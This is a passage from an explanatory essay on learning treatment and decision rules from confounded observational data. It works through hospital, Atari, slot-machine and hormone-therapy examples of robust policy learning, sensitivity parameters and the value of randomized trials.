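This reassurance does not hold when the size of the effect matters. If side effects made the drug worthwhile only for a gain of at least 0.20, an estimate of +0.40 would wrongly justify treating everyone, since the true effect is only +0.10. If the hospital had only enough of the drug for half of the patients, it would have to rank groups by how much they benefit. Different amounts of confounding in each group could then put them in the wrong order, even if the drug helped all of them.

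### Decisions in sequence

Doctors often make a series of decisions, such as adjusting a dose every morning. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that learns rules for such problems. At each step there is a state (what the records show about the patient), an action, a reward and a next state. A common method estimates Q(s, a), the best total reward obtainable after taking action a in state s:

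Q(s, a) = E[ reward + γ · max over a′ of Q(next state, a′) ]

where γ is between 0 and 1 and gives less weight to later rewards. To use this equation, an analyst has to know the reward that each action causes and the next state that it leads to. If treatment at every step is ignorable given the recorded state, the analyst can read both from old records. A hidden confounder distorts both.

Suppose a doctor gives a drug that does nothing to 80% of mild cases and 20% of severe ones. Mild patients have a 0.8 chance of being comfortable today and a 0.9 chance of being strong tomorrow. For severe patients, the chances are 0.4 and 0.3. There are equal numbers of mild and severe patients, and the records don't show which patients are which.

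| | Comfortable today | Strong tomorrow | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded, with the drug | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.50 |
| Recorded, without the drug | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| True, with or without it | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

If each good day is worth one point, the drug appears to be worth 0.60 points. Less than half of this comes from today's reward, and the rest comes from the mistaken estimate that the drug leads to a better state tomorrow. In a longer sequence, the estimated value of tomorrow's state also contains errors, and the equation carries them back into today's decision.

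Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately created this problem in twelve Atari video games. An expert player that could see the whole screen supplied the demonstrations, but the learning programs saw only part of it. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the learning programs couldn't see the opponent. The expert tended to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so central shots looked better in the data than they are.

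The standard learner was a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate Q. Li and colleagues compared it with a version designed for confounded data, which assumes the worst about actions the expert did not take. They trained each for a million steps and averaged the results over five runs. Scores in the last row are scaled so that random play is 0 and the expert is 1.

| Average score | Expert | Random play | Standard, expert's data | Standard, own play | Robust, expert's data |
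|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.7 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | 0.1 | −9.8 | −0.6 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 131.2 |
| Mean of all 12 games, rescaled | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.04 |

In these three games, the standard learner did no better than random play, even though it had learned from an expert. Giving it a memory of earlier frames didn't help, and its rescaled mean with that memory was 0.09. The robust version beat the expert in seven of the twelve games.

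But these numbers don't isolate the effect of confounding. The program that learned from its own play chose actions using only what it could see, so its data had no hidden confounding, yet it scored only 0.13. Li and colleagues report that it usually began to improve after about three million steps, so short training caused part of the failure. Poor overlap may also have contributed. An expert rarely makes bad moves, so its games contain little evidence that those moves are bad. Assuming the worst about untried moves helps with poor overlap as well as with confounding.

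The games also violate the theory's assumption that the hidden factor is drawn independently at each step. In Pong, for example, the opponent's position is close to where it was a moment earlier.

Li and colleagues conclude that "scaling on confounded data does not scale performance". This agrees with the hospital example, where a bigger sample only made the wrong choice more certain. But every program in their comparison had the same training budget, so the comparison doesn't test the claim directly. They suggest that the same problem affects language models trained on human preferences, since emotions and culture influence people's ratings in ways that a prompt doesn't record, but their experiments cover only games.

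### Variables that are missing only at deployment

Sometimes the old records contain the confounder, but the new rule can't use it. A hospital may have recorded severity for years and now want a rule for the reception desk, where nobody has examined the patient yet. A law may forbid a lender from using a characteristic that past loan officers considered. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) study this situation for sequences of decisions in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, where "runtime" means the time when the rule is in use.

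This is a much easier problem than hidden confounding, because ignorability can still hold given everything in the records. The analyst must keep the variable when estimating the value of a rule, even though the rule ignores it. At each step, the weight is

(probability of the action under the new rule, given what it can see) / (probability under the old practice, given everything recorded)

A common mistake is to delete the unavailable variable from the data at the start. In the hidden-severity example, deleting severity would give an estimate of 0.60 for treating everyone. Including severity in the denominator gives the correct estimate of 0.45.

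The weights multiply over several steps. If clinicians chose some actions only 20% of the time under the old practice, a patient's weight can reach 5⁵, or 3,125, after five steps, so a few patients may dominate the estimate.

Even with correct weights, a rule that can't use severity may do worse than one that can. Suppose the drug lowered recovery from 0.8 to 0.7 for mild cases but raised it from 0.3 to 0.4 for severe ones. A doctor who could see severity would treat only the severe cases, and 60% of all patients would recover. At the reception desk, where severity is unknown, treating everyone and treating no one both give 55%. More records wouldn't close this gap of 5 percentage points, but the hospital can estimate it from the old data and decide whether an examination at the desk is worth the cost.

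Kim and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with 23 covariates, 3 of which the treatment rule could not use. As those 3 became stronger confounders, the method that deleted them produced worse rules, and its 95% confidence intervals missed the true value far too often. The method that kept them in the weights produced rules almost as good as those that could use all 23.

In a simulator of Alzheimer's disease, the two methods learned about equally good rules, so the correction made little difference. The information the rule could use at deployment mattered more. Adding the patient's disease subtype raised the rule's value by 6.05, while adding any one of the other five withheld variables changed it by less than 0.15.

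### The greedy casino

A new rule can also use information that the records lack, because the person making the decision may still be there. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, illustrate this with an invented casino that has two slot machines. Gamblers' choices depend, without their realizing it, on whether they are drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. The casino knows this and has programmed each machine to pay less to the gamblers who are drawn to it.

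| Gambler | Lights | Inclined to play | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | Machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Blinking | Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | Off | Machine 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | Blinking | Machine 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

All four situations are equally common. The law requires machines to pay out at least 30% of the time, so inspectors run a randomized trial, assigning gamblers to machines by coin flip. In the trial, each machine pays out 30% of the time, the average of its column, so the casino passes. But gamblers who choose for themselves win only 15% of the time on either machine.

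Neither set of data favours one machine, so a rule that sends everyone to the same machine wins 30% of the time at best. Gamblers who play the machine they don't feel like playing win 45% of the time. They don't need to know about the lights or the drink, because their inclination carries enough information about both.

The trial and the casino's records together are enough to discover this. Half of all gamblers are inclined to play machine 1, and the records show that they win 15% of the time when they do. The trial shows that machine 1 pays 30% across all gamblers. If z is the rate at which gamblers inclined towards machine 2 would win on machine 1, then

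0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × z

and z is 0.45. With more than two machines, this subtraction no longer works in general. Bareinboim and colleagues propose asking people what they are about to do and then randomizing, so that inclination becomes a recorded covariate.

The simulation ran Thompson sampling for 1,000 plays and was repeated 1,000 times. Thompson sampling is a standard algorithm that chooses each machine with probability equal to its current estimated chance of being the better one. Regret here is the expected number of wins lost compared with a player who knows about the drink and the lights.

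| | Greedy casino | A second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Inclination added as an input | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Inclination, casino records and a faster search | 0.94 | 4.71 |

In the second casino, machine 1 has the higher win rate in the records (0.40 against 0.15), but machine 2 has a slightly higher win rate in a randomized trial (0.375 against 0.35). A gambler who follows the trial wins 37.5% of the time, and one who goes against their inclination again wins 45%. In both casinos, most of the improvement came from taking the gambler's inclination into account. Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim, in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, warn that an algorithm that averages over hidden confounders may accumulate regret without limit.

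Real doctors and patients are not usually up against an adversary, so their inclinations may be worth following. In the earlier example where patients chose for themselves, the recovery rates were:

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 500 patients who wanted the drug | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 500 patients who refused it | 0.20 | 0.40 |

A perfect randomized trial that ignored these preferences would find recovery rates of 0.40 with the drug and 0.30 without it. The hospital would then give the drug to everyone, and 100 fewer patients in every 1,000 would recover than when they chose for themselves. The trial's estimate of the ATE is correct, but it averages over what the patients knew, and that knowledge also made the hospital's original estimate wrong.

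Knowing the doctor's inclination doesn't always improve the treatment rule. In the hidden-severity world, the drug harms the patients the doctor is inclined to treat as much as it harms the others, so the best rule is to treat no one.

A rule that uses inclination also depends on people continuing to form their inclinations in the same way. A doctor who knows that a computer will make the final decision may examine patients less carefully, which would make the doctor's first impression less informative. Overruling people also reduces their autonomy, and *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a trade-off between better outcomes and more autonomy for the decision-maker.

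## Can a treatment rule be learned safely without ignorability?

Without ignorability, the hospital can use its records to find only a range for each treatment rule's policy value. To choose between rules whose ranges overlap, it needs a criterion, and three common criteria lead to different choices for the same 1,000 patients.

### Three ways to choose

One option is to treat no one by default and give the drug only if it is certain to improve recovery. The lower bound on the ATE reaches zero at Γ = 1.5, so the hospital treats everyone if it is willing to assume that Γ is below 1.5, and otherwise treats no one.

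Another option is to pick the rule with the best worst case. At Γ = 2, the recovery rate would be at least 0.45 if everyone took the drug and at least 0.30 if no one did, so the hospital treats everyone. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* that this criterion and the default-keeping criterion agree under ignorability but can differ without it. The default-keeping criterion compares the drug's worst case, 0.45, with the best case without the drug, 0.55, while the worst-case criterion compares it with the worst case without the drug, 0.30. The two criteria lead to different decisions whenever the drug's worst case lies between the worst and best cases without it.

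The worst-case criterion can lead to strange choices if Γ has no limit. In the drug's worst case, none of the untreated patients would have recovered with it, so its value is the number of recorded recoveries with the drug divided by the total number of patients. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients took a drug and 320 of them recovered, while 180 of the other 200 recovered without it. The worst-case value is 320/1,000, or 0.32, for the drug and 180/1,000, or 0.18, for no drug. The criterion favors the drug only because more patients took it, even though 40% of patients recovered with it and 90% recovered without it.

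The third criterion is minimax regret, which picks the rule whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret here is the shortfall against treating everyone or treating no one, whichever is truly better. Under Manski's bounds, the ATE lies between −0.40 and +0.60. If the hospital gives the drug to a random share p of patients, its regret is

- 0.60 × (1 − p) if the ATE is +0.60, because some patients miss a helpful drug;
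- 0.40 × p if the ATE is −0.40, because some patients get a harmful one.

The larger of the two regrets is smallest when they are equal, at p = 0.6. Treating a random 60% of patients therefore has a maximum regret of 0.24, compared with 0.40 for treating everyone and 0.60 for treating no one. In the general formula given by Jin and colleagues, when the range includes zero, the share to treat is the upper bound divided by the width of the range.

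| Γ | ATE | Keep the default of no treatment | Best worst case | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | +0.12 to +0.27 | Treat everyone | Treat everyone | Treat everyone |
| 2 | −0.10 to +0.40 | Treat no one | Treat everyone | Treat 80% (regret at most 0.08) |
| 4 | −0.25 to +0.50 | Treat no one | Treat everyone | Treat 67% (at most 0.17) |
| No limit | −0.40 to +0.60 | Treat no one | Treat everyone | Treat 60% (at most 0.24) |

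No criterion is best in every world that fits the records. In the hidden-severity world, where the drug is harmful, 55% of patients recover if no one gets it, 45% if everyone does and 49% if a random 60% do. In the lottery world, where it helps, the figures are 40%, 60% and 52%.

### Which default?

Under the default-keeping criterion, the same records can lead a hospital to treat everyone or no one, depending on its default. If its default were to treat everyone, it would stop only if the drug were certain to do harm. The upper bound on the ATE is at least +0.20 at every Γ, so the hospital would never stop.

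Jin and colleagues also consider letting people go on choosing as they did before. The hospital can calculate the recovery rate under this option exactly from its records, and it is 0.50. If the hospital adds this option to the list and picks the one with the best worst case, it treats everyone when Γ is below 1.5 and otherwise leaves the decision to the doctor. In the hidden-severity world, leaving the decision to the doctor keeps the recovery rate at 0.50 instead of lowering it to 0.45. This assumes that the doctor continues to decide in the same way.

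### Kallus and Zhou's method

Kallus and Zhou developed the default-keeping criterion into a method for patients with many covariates. The default, which they call the baseline, is usually the current standard of care.

1. Estimate the propensity scores from the records, and calculate each person's inverse probability weight.
2. Choose Γ, which sets limits on each person's true weight under Tan's model.
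3. For a candidate rule, imagine an adversary who sets every weight within these limits to make the rule look as bad as possible next to the baseline. Within each treatment group, the adversary sorts people by how much their outcomes favour the rule, then gives the lowest weights to those above some cutoff and the highest weights to those below it. A computer only has to find the cutoff.
4. Search over the candidate rules for the one with the best worst case. If no rule's worst case beats the baseline, keep the baseline.

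In the hospital at Γ = 2, the weights must lie between 1.5 and 3. Suppose the baseline is to treat no one and the candidate rule is to treat everyone. In the worst case, the 300 treated patients who recovered get a weight of 1.5 and the 200 who did not get a weight of 3, so the recovery rate with the drug is 450/1,050 = 0.43. The weights are reversed for the untreated, so the rate without the drug is 600/1,050 = 0.57. Treating everyone could therefore lower the recovery rate by as much as 0.14, so the hospital keeps the baseline.

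This is more pessimistic than the bound of −0.10 in the table above. The adversary's weights make the 500 treated patients represent 1,050 people, but the hospital has only 1,000. Dividing by 1,050 corrects the total but effectively lowers the smaller weight from 1.5 to 1.43, which is outside the limit. Kallus and Zhou describe their range as sharp, while Jin and colleagues call their bound loose. The hospital example supports Jin and colleagues, although the decision changes at Γ = 1.5 with either bound.

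The choice of baseline matters more in the robust method than under ignorability. Under ignorability, changing the baseline shifts every rule's estimated advantage by the same amount, so the same rule still ranks first. In the robust method, a patient whom the rule and the baseline would treat alike adds nothing to the comparison, whatever their weight. The worst case depends only on patients whom the rule and the baseline would treat differently, so changing the baseline can change which rule ranks first.

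### The improvement guarantee

Kallus and Zhou prove that, with high probability,

true shortfall against the baseline ≤ estimated worst-case shortfall + C/√n

where n is the number of people. The constant C depends on the range of the outcomes, the flexibility of the list of rules and the smallest true assignment probability. If the baseline is on the list, the estimated worst-case shortfall of the chosen rule is never positive, because the baseline has no shortfall against itself. The chosen rule therefore can't be worse than the baseline by more than the sampling term. If the estimate is negative enough to outweigh that term, the rule is certain to be an improvement, and the analyst can check this from the records without identifying any treatment effect.

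The guarantee holds only if the true weights lie within the limits set by Γ, which an analyst can't confirm from the records. In the hidden-severity world, this requires a Γ of at least 2. An analyst who chose 1.2 would calculate that treating everyone gains at least 0.11, when the hospital would actually lose 0.10. A Γ of 1.6 is also too low, but an analyst who chose it would correctly keep the baseline.

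### Tests on simulated data and hormone therapy

Kallus and Zhou first simulated 50 data sets of 200 people each. The hidden confounder was whether a person would do better with the treatment. If so, their odds of treatment were 1.5 times as high as their five covariates implied, and if not, the odds were lower by the same factor. Ordinary weighting and causal forests, a machine-learning method for estimating effects, both assume ignorability and produced worse rules than the robust method.

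For a more realistic test, they learned rules for hormone therapy from 48,458 women in the observational part of the Women's Health Initiative and evaluated them on 13,594 women in its randomized trial. They used systolic blood pressure as the outcome, not heart disease, and subtracted a fixed bonus for women on hormones to represent benefits such as relief from menopausal symptoms. The baseline was to treat no one.

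The table shows how the robust rules changed the average outcome in the trial compared with the baseline, for selected bonuses. Lower blood pressure is better, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Bonus for treatment | Γ = 1.05 | Γ = 1.15 | Γ = 1.20 | Γ = 1.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.26 | +0.07 | +0.08 | +0.01 |
| 0.79 | +0.86 | −0.40 | −0.51 | 0.00 |
| 0.93 | +0.24 | −0.21 | −0.47 | +0.08 |
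| 1.21 | +0.08 | +0.48 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| 1.50 | −0.37 | −0.32 | −0.30 | +0.03 |

Setting Γ to 1.05 nearly assumes ignorability, and the resulting rules did harm in four of these five cases. With bonuses of 0.79 and 0.93, allowing for somewhat more confounding turned the harm into a benefit. When the improvement was moderate, the rules tended to treat younger women, which fits the medical view that hormones are riskier for older women whose arteries already contain plaque. With the largest bonus, treatment was good for most women, and the rules learned with a high Γ lost that benefit.

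The results are less reassuring about safety. With a bonus of 1.21, raising Γ from 1.05 to 1.15 made the rule worse, and it fell 0.48 short of a baseline that the method is meant to do no worse than. Chance may explain part of this, and it could also explain some of the improvements. If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 17 points, a comparison between the two halves of the trial has a standard error of about 0.3.

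The range of Γ for which the rules improved on the baseline was also narrow, about 1.15 to 1.25 with a bonus of 0.93. To choose Γ without looking at the trial, Kallus and Zhou left out recorded covariates one at a time. Leaving one out usually changed the odds of treatment by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, though a few covariates, such as age, mattered more. They also calculated how badly a rule learned with one Γ could do if the true Γ were larger. A rule learned with 1.14 did no worse than the baseline for a true Γ up to about 1.2, while one learned with 1.05 could do much worse. Choosing Γ this way is sensible only if no hidden confounder is as important as age.

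### Sharper and more efficient estimates

*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the adversary's search with a formula for the worst possible mean outcome at the chosen Γ, for each kind of patient and each treatment. A rule's worst case is an average of these outcomes. The bounds are sharp, and a correction removes the main effect of errors in the estimated propensity scores and outcomes. The resulting estimator is efficient, meaning it has the lowest variance achievable in large samples. In Kallus and Zhou's method, by contrast, a single cutoff determines everyone's weight, so errors in a few propensity scores can change the weights of the whole sample.

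Hess and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data. They averaged the results over ten runs and gave both robust methods the true Γ. The table shows each method's improvement over assigning treatment at random.

| True Γ | Ordinary weighting | Doubly robust, assuming ignorability | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
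| 8 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The new method was much better under strong confounding. At Γ = 2, ordinary weighting performed best and the new method performed worst, probably because the confounding was too weak to change many decisions, so caution only made its results worse.

Part of the difference between the two robust methods comes from their criteria rather than their estimators. Kallus and Zhou's method returns to the baseline as Γ grows, while Hess and colleagues' method has no baseline and looks for the rule with the best worst case. Hess and colleagues describe the two objectives as equivalent, but at Γ = 2 they lead to opposite recommendations for the hospital. The claimed equivalence depends on a loose bound for improvement, which subtracts the baseline's best case from the candidate rule's worst case. When treating no one is compared with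 itself, this bound is 0.30 − 0.55 = −0.25, although the true improvement is zero.

They also used a randomized trial of aspirin, heparin, both or neither after a stroke. To create hidden confounding, they dropped 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then deleted blood pressure from the data. Their method produced the best rule of those compared, with Γ set to 24. But if the four treatments were equally common to begin with, dropping these patients creates a Γ of only about 2. An analyst who had judged the confounding correctly would not have chosen 24, so the result is weak evidence that the method works when Γ matches the confounding.

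Jin and colleagues derive sharp bounds for both the default-keeping and the worst-case criterion, and estimate them with a doubly robust method. Kallus and Zhou's guarantee needs propensity scores whose errors shrink like 1/√n, which usually requires knowing the right form of model. The doubly robust method allows flexible machine-learning estimates whose errors shrink more slowly. Its regret is still of order √(v/n), where v is the flexibility of the list of rules, but this regret is measured in the worst-case value rather than the true value.

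In their simulations, with 2,000 people and a true Γ of about 4.5, a method that assumed ignorability treated 95% of people. The default-keeping rule gave the best average outcomes when Γ was set to about 2.7, well below the true value. Setting Γ to its true value protects against the worst case consistent with the data, and the simulated case was less severe than that.

They then applied both criteria to 9,223 applicants to an American job training programme. The programme randomly assigned eligibility, but about 23% of people did not follow their assignment, so people partly chose whether to train. The rule learned under ignorability assigned training to almost everyone. At Γ = 1.5 or more, the default-keeping rule assigned it to almost no one. At Γ = 2, the worst-case rule assigned it to people with at least 10.5 years of education and previous earnings below $35,144.

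Jin and colleagues present that rule as useful targeting, but it conflicts with their own choice of Γ. They calculated separate bounds using the random eligibility as an instrument, and by that standard Γ should be 4.5 for the worst-case criterion. At Γ values of 2.5 and above, the rule assigned only about 5% of applicants to training.

### Is this much caution justified?

These methods replace one untestable assumption with another, since the records don't reveal Γ. The new assumption is weaker, because any Γ above 1 allows for ignorability as well as for some departure from it. Under the default-keeping criterion, the hospital doesn't need to know Γ exactly and only has to decide whether it could be 1.5 or more. That is still hard to judge when the doctor may have watched patients breathing, and the hospital will often have to conclude that the records don't justify a change.

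Confounding may also seem unlikely to push every patient's weight in the most harmful direction at once. Kallus and Zhou offer a version that also limits the average change in the weights. In the hospital at Γ = 2, suppose the average change is at most a quarter of the largest change Γ allows for one patient. The worst case for treating everyone then rises from a loss of 0.14 to a gain of about 0.07, and the hospital gives everyone the drug. In the hidden-severity world this is the wrong decision, because the true weights exceed the average limit. The limit makes the method less cautious, but it is another assumption that the hospital can't check with its data.

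The most practical objection is that caution can preserve a bad practice. If the hospital already treated everyone and used that as its default, it would keep doing so at every Γ, and in the hidden-severity world 100 fewer patients in every 1,000 would recover than if it treated no one. Kallus and Zhou reply that a standard of care usually has prior evidence behind it. That reply is weak when the practice is a habit rather than the result of randomized trials. Even in their own case study, doctors had increasingly prescribed hormones to prevent heart disease without evidence from trials, and prescriptions fell by 80% after the Women's Health Initiative trial. Minimax regret avoids this bias towards existing practice because it counts a missed benefit the same as a harm of equal size.

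### Instruments and other populations

More information can settle the choice when the criteria lead to different rules. Using the pharmacy's shortages as an instrument bounds the ATE between −0.26 and +0.42, without any limit on Γ. The minimax-regret rule is then to treat 62% of patients, and the maximum regret falls from 0.24 to 0.16.

Evidence can also come from a trial done elsewhere. Suppose another hospital ran a randomized trial, recorded severity, and found recovery rates of 0.7 with the drug and 0.8 without it for mild cases, and 0.2 and 0.3 for severe ones. If 80% of its patients were mild cases, its overall rates were 0.60 and 0.70. The first hospital can't copy those rates, because only half of its own patients are mild cases. But if it examines a sample of its patients to learn this share, it can reweight the trial results to get the correct rates for its own patients, 0.45 with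 the drug and 0.55 without it.

Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, study much harder versions of this problem, where every data set may be confounded and no single one is enough. They combine data from several populations with instruments, negative controls and proxies, which are recorded variables that carry information about the hidden confounder. They then choose the rule that does best in the worst case allowed by the remaining statistical uncertainty. For simple linear models with one decision per person, the loss from limited data shrinks at the rate 1/√n.

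The analyst still has to know which causal relationships are the same in each population. In the two-hospital example, this means knowing that patients of equal severity would respond equally well in either hospital. This assumption resembles ignorability, with the choice of hospital in place of the choice of treatment, and it fails if one hospital has better nurses.

### The price of a small trial

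A randomized trial needs no such assumption if it enrols the hospital's own patients. With half of the patients on the drug and recovery rates near 0.5, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 1/√N, where N is the number of patients. A trial of 64 people gives a 95% confidence interval about 0.5 wide, the same width as the bounds at Γ = 2, which stay that wide even with unlimited observational records. A larger trial would give a narrower interval.

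The trial gives half of its patients the worse treatment. Suppose the drug lowers the recovery rate by 0.10, as in the hidden-severity world, and the hospital will use whichever rule looks better in the trial for its next 10,000 patients. Losses in the table are relative to treating no one.

| Patients in the trial | Chance of choosing the wrong rule | Recoveries lost in the trial | Expected recoveries lost afterwards | Total |
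|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 5 | 159 | 164 |
| 400 | 2% | 20 | 23 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 1 | 51 |

Without a trial, an analyst who assumed ignorability would treat everyone and lose 1,000 recoveries. A trial of 400 is well worth running here, and would be even if the hospital had far fewer future patients. A trial may not be worth running for a rare disease, or when the outcome takes ten years to appear.

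A trial harms its participants more when they would have chosen well for themselves. In the example where patients had a good sense of how the drug would affect them, half recovered when they made their own choices, but only 35% would recover if a coin flip decided. A trial of 400 patients would therefore lead to 60 fewer recoveries than letting them choose.

A hospital that uses the minimax-regret lottery is also running a randomized trial. By giving the drug to a random 60% of its next 1,000 patients, it would estimate the effect with a standard error of about 0.03, and could then switch to whichever rule was better. This makes the lottery easier to defend as a temporary policy than as a permanent one.

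The old records can still make the experiment more efficient. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a two-stage approach in which a learner starts from confounded records and then refines its rule through experiments. The hospital's records give a range for each treatment's recovery rate. At Γ = 1.2, the two ranges don't overlap, so anyone confident of that Γ doesn't need to experiment. At Γ = 2, they do overlap, so the hospital needs an experiment to choose between the treatments, but it can ignore possibilities such as a recovery rate of 0.90 with the drug. With no limit on Γ, the ranges always overlap, so the hospital can never eliminate either treatment using the records alone.
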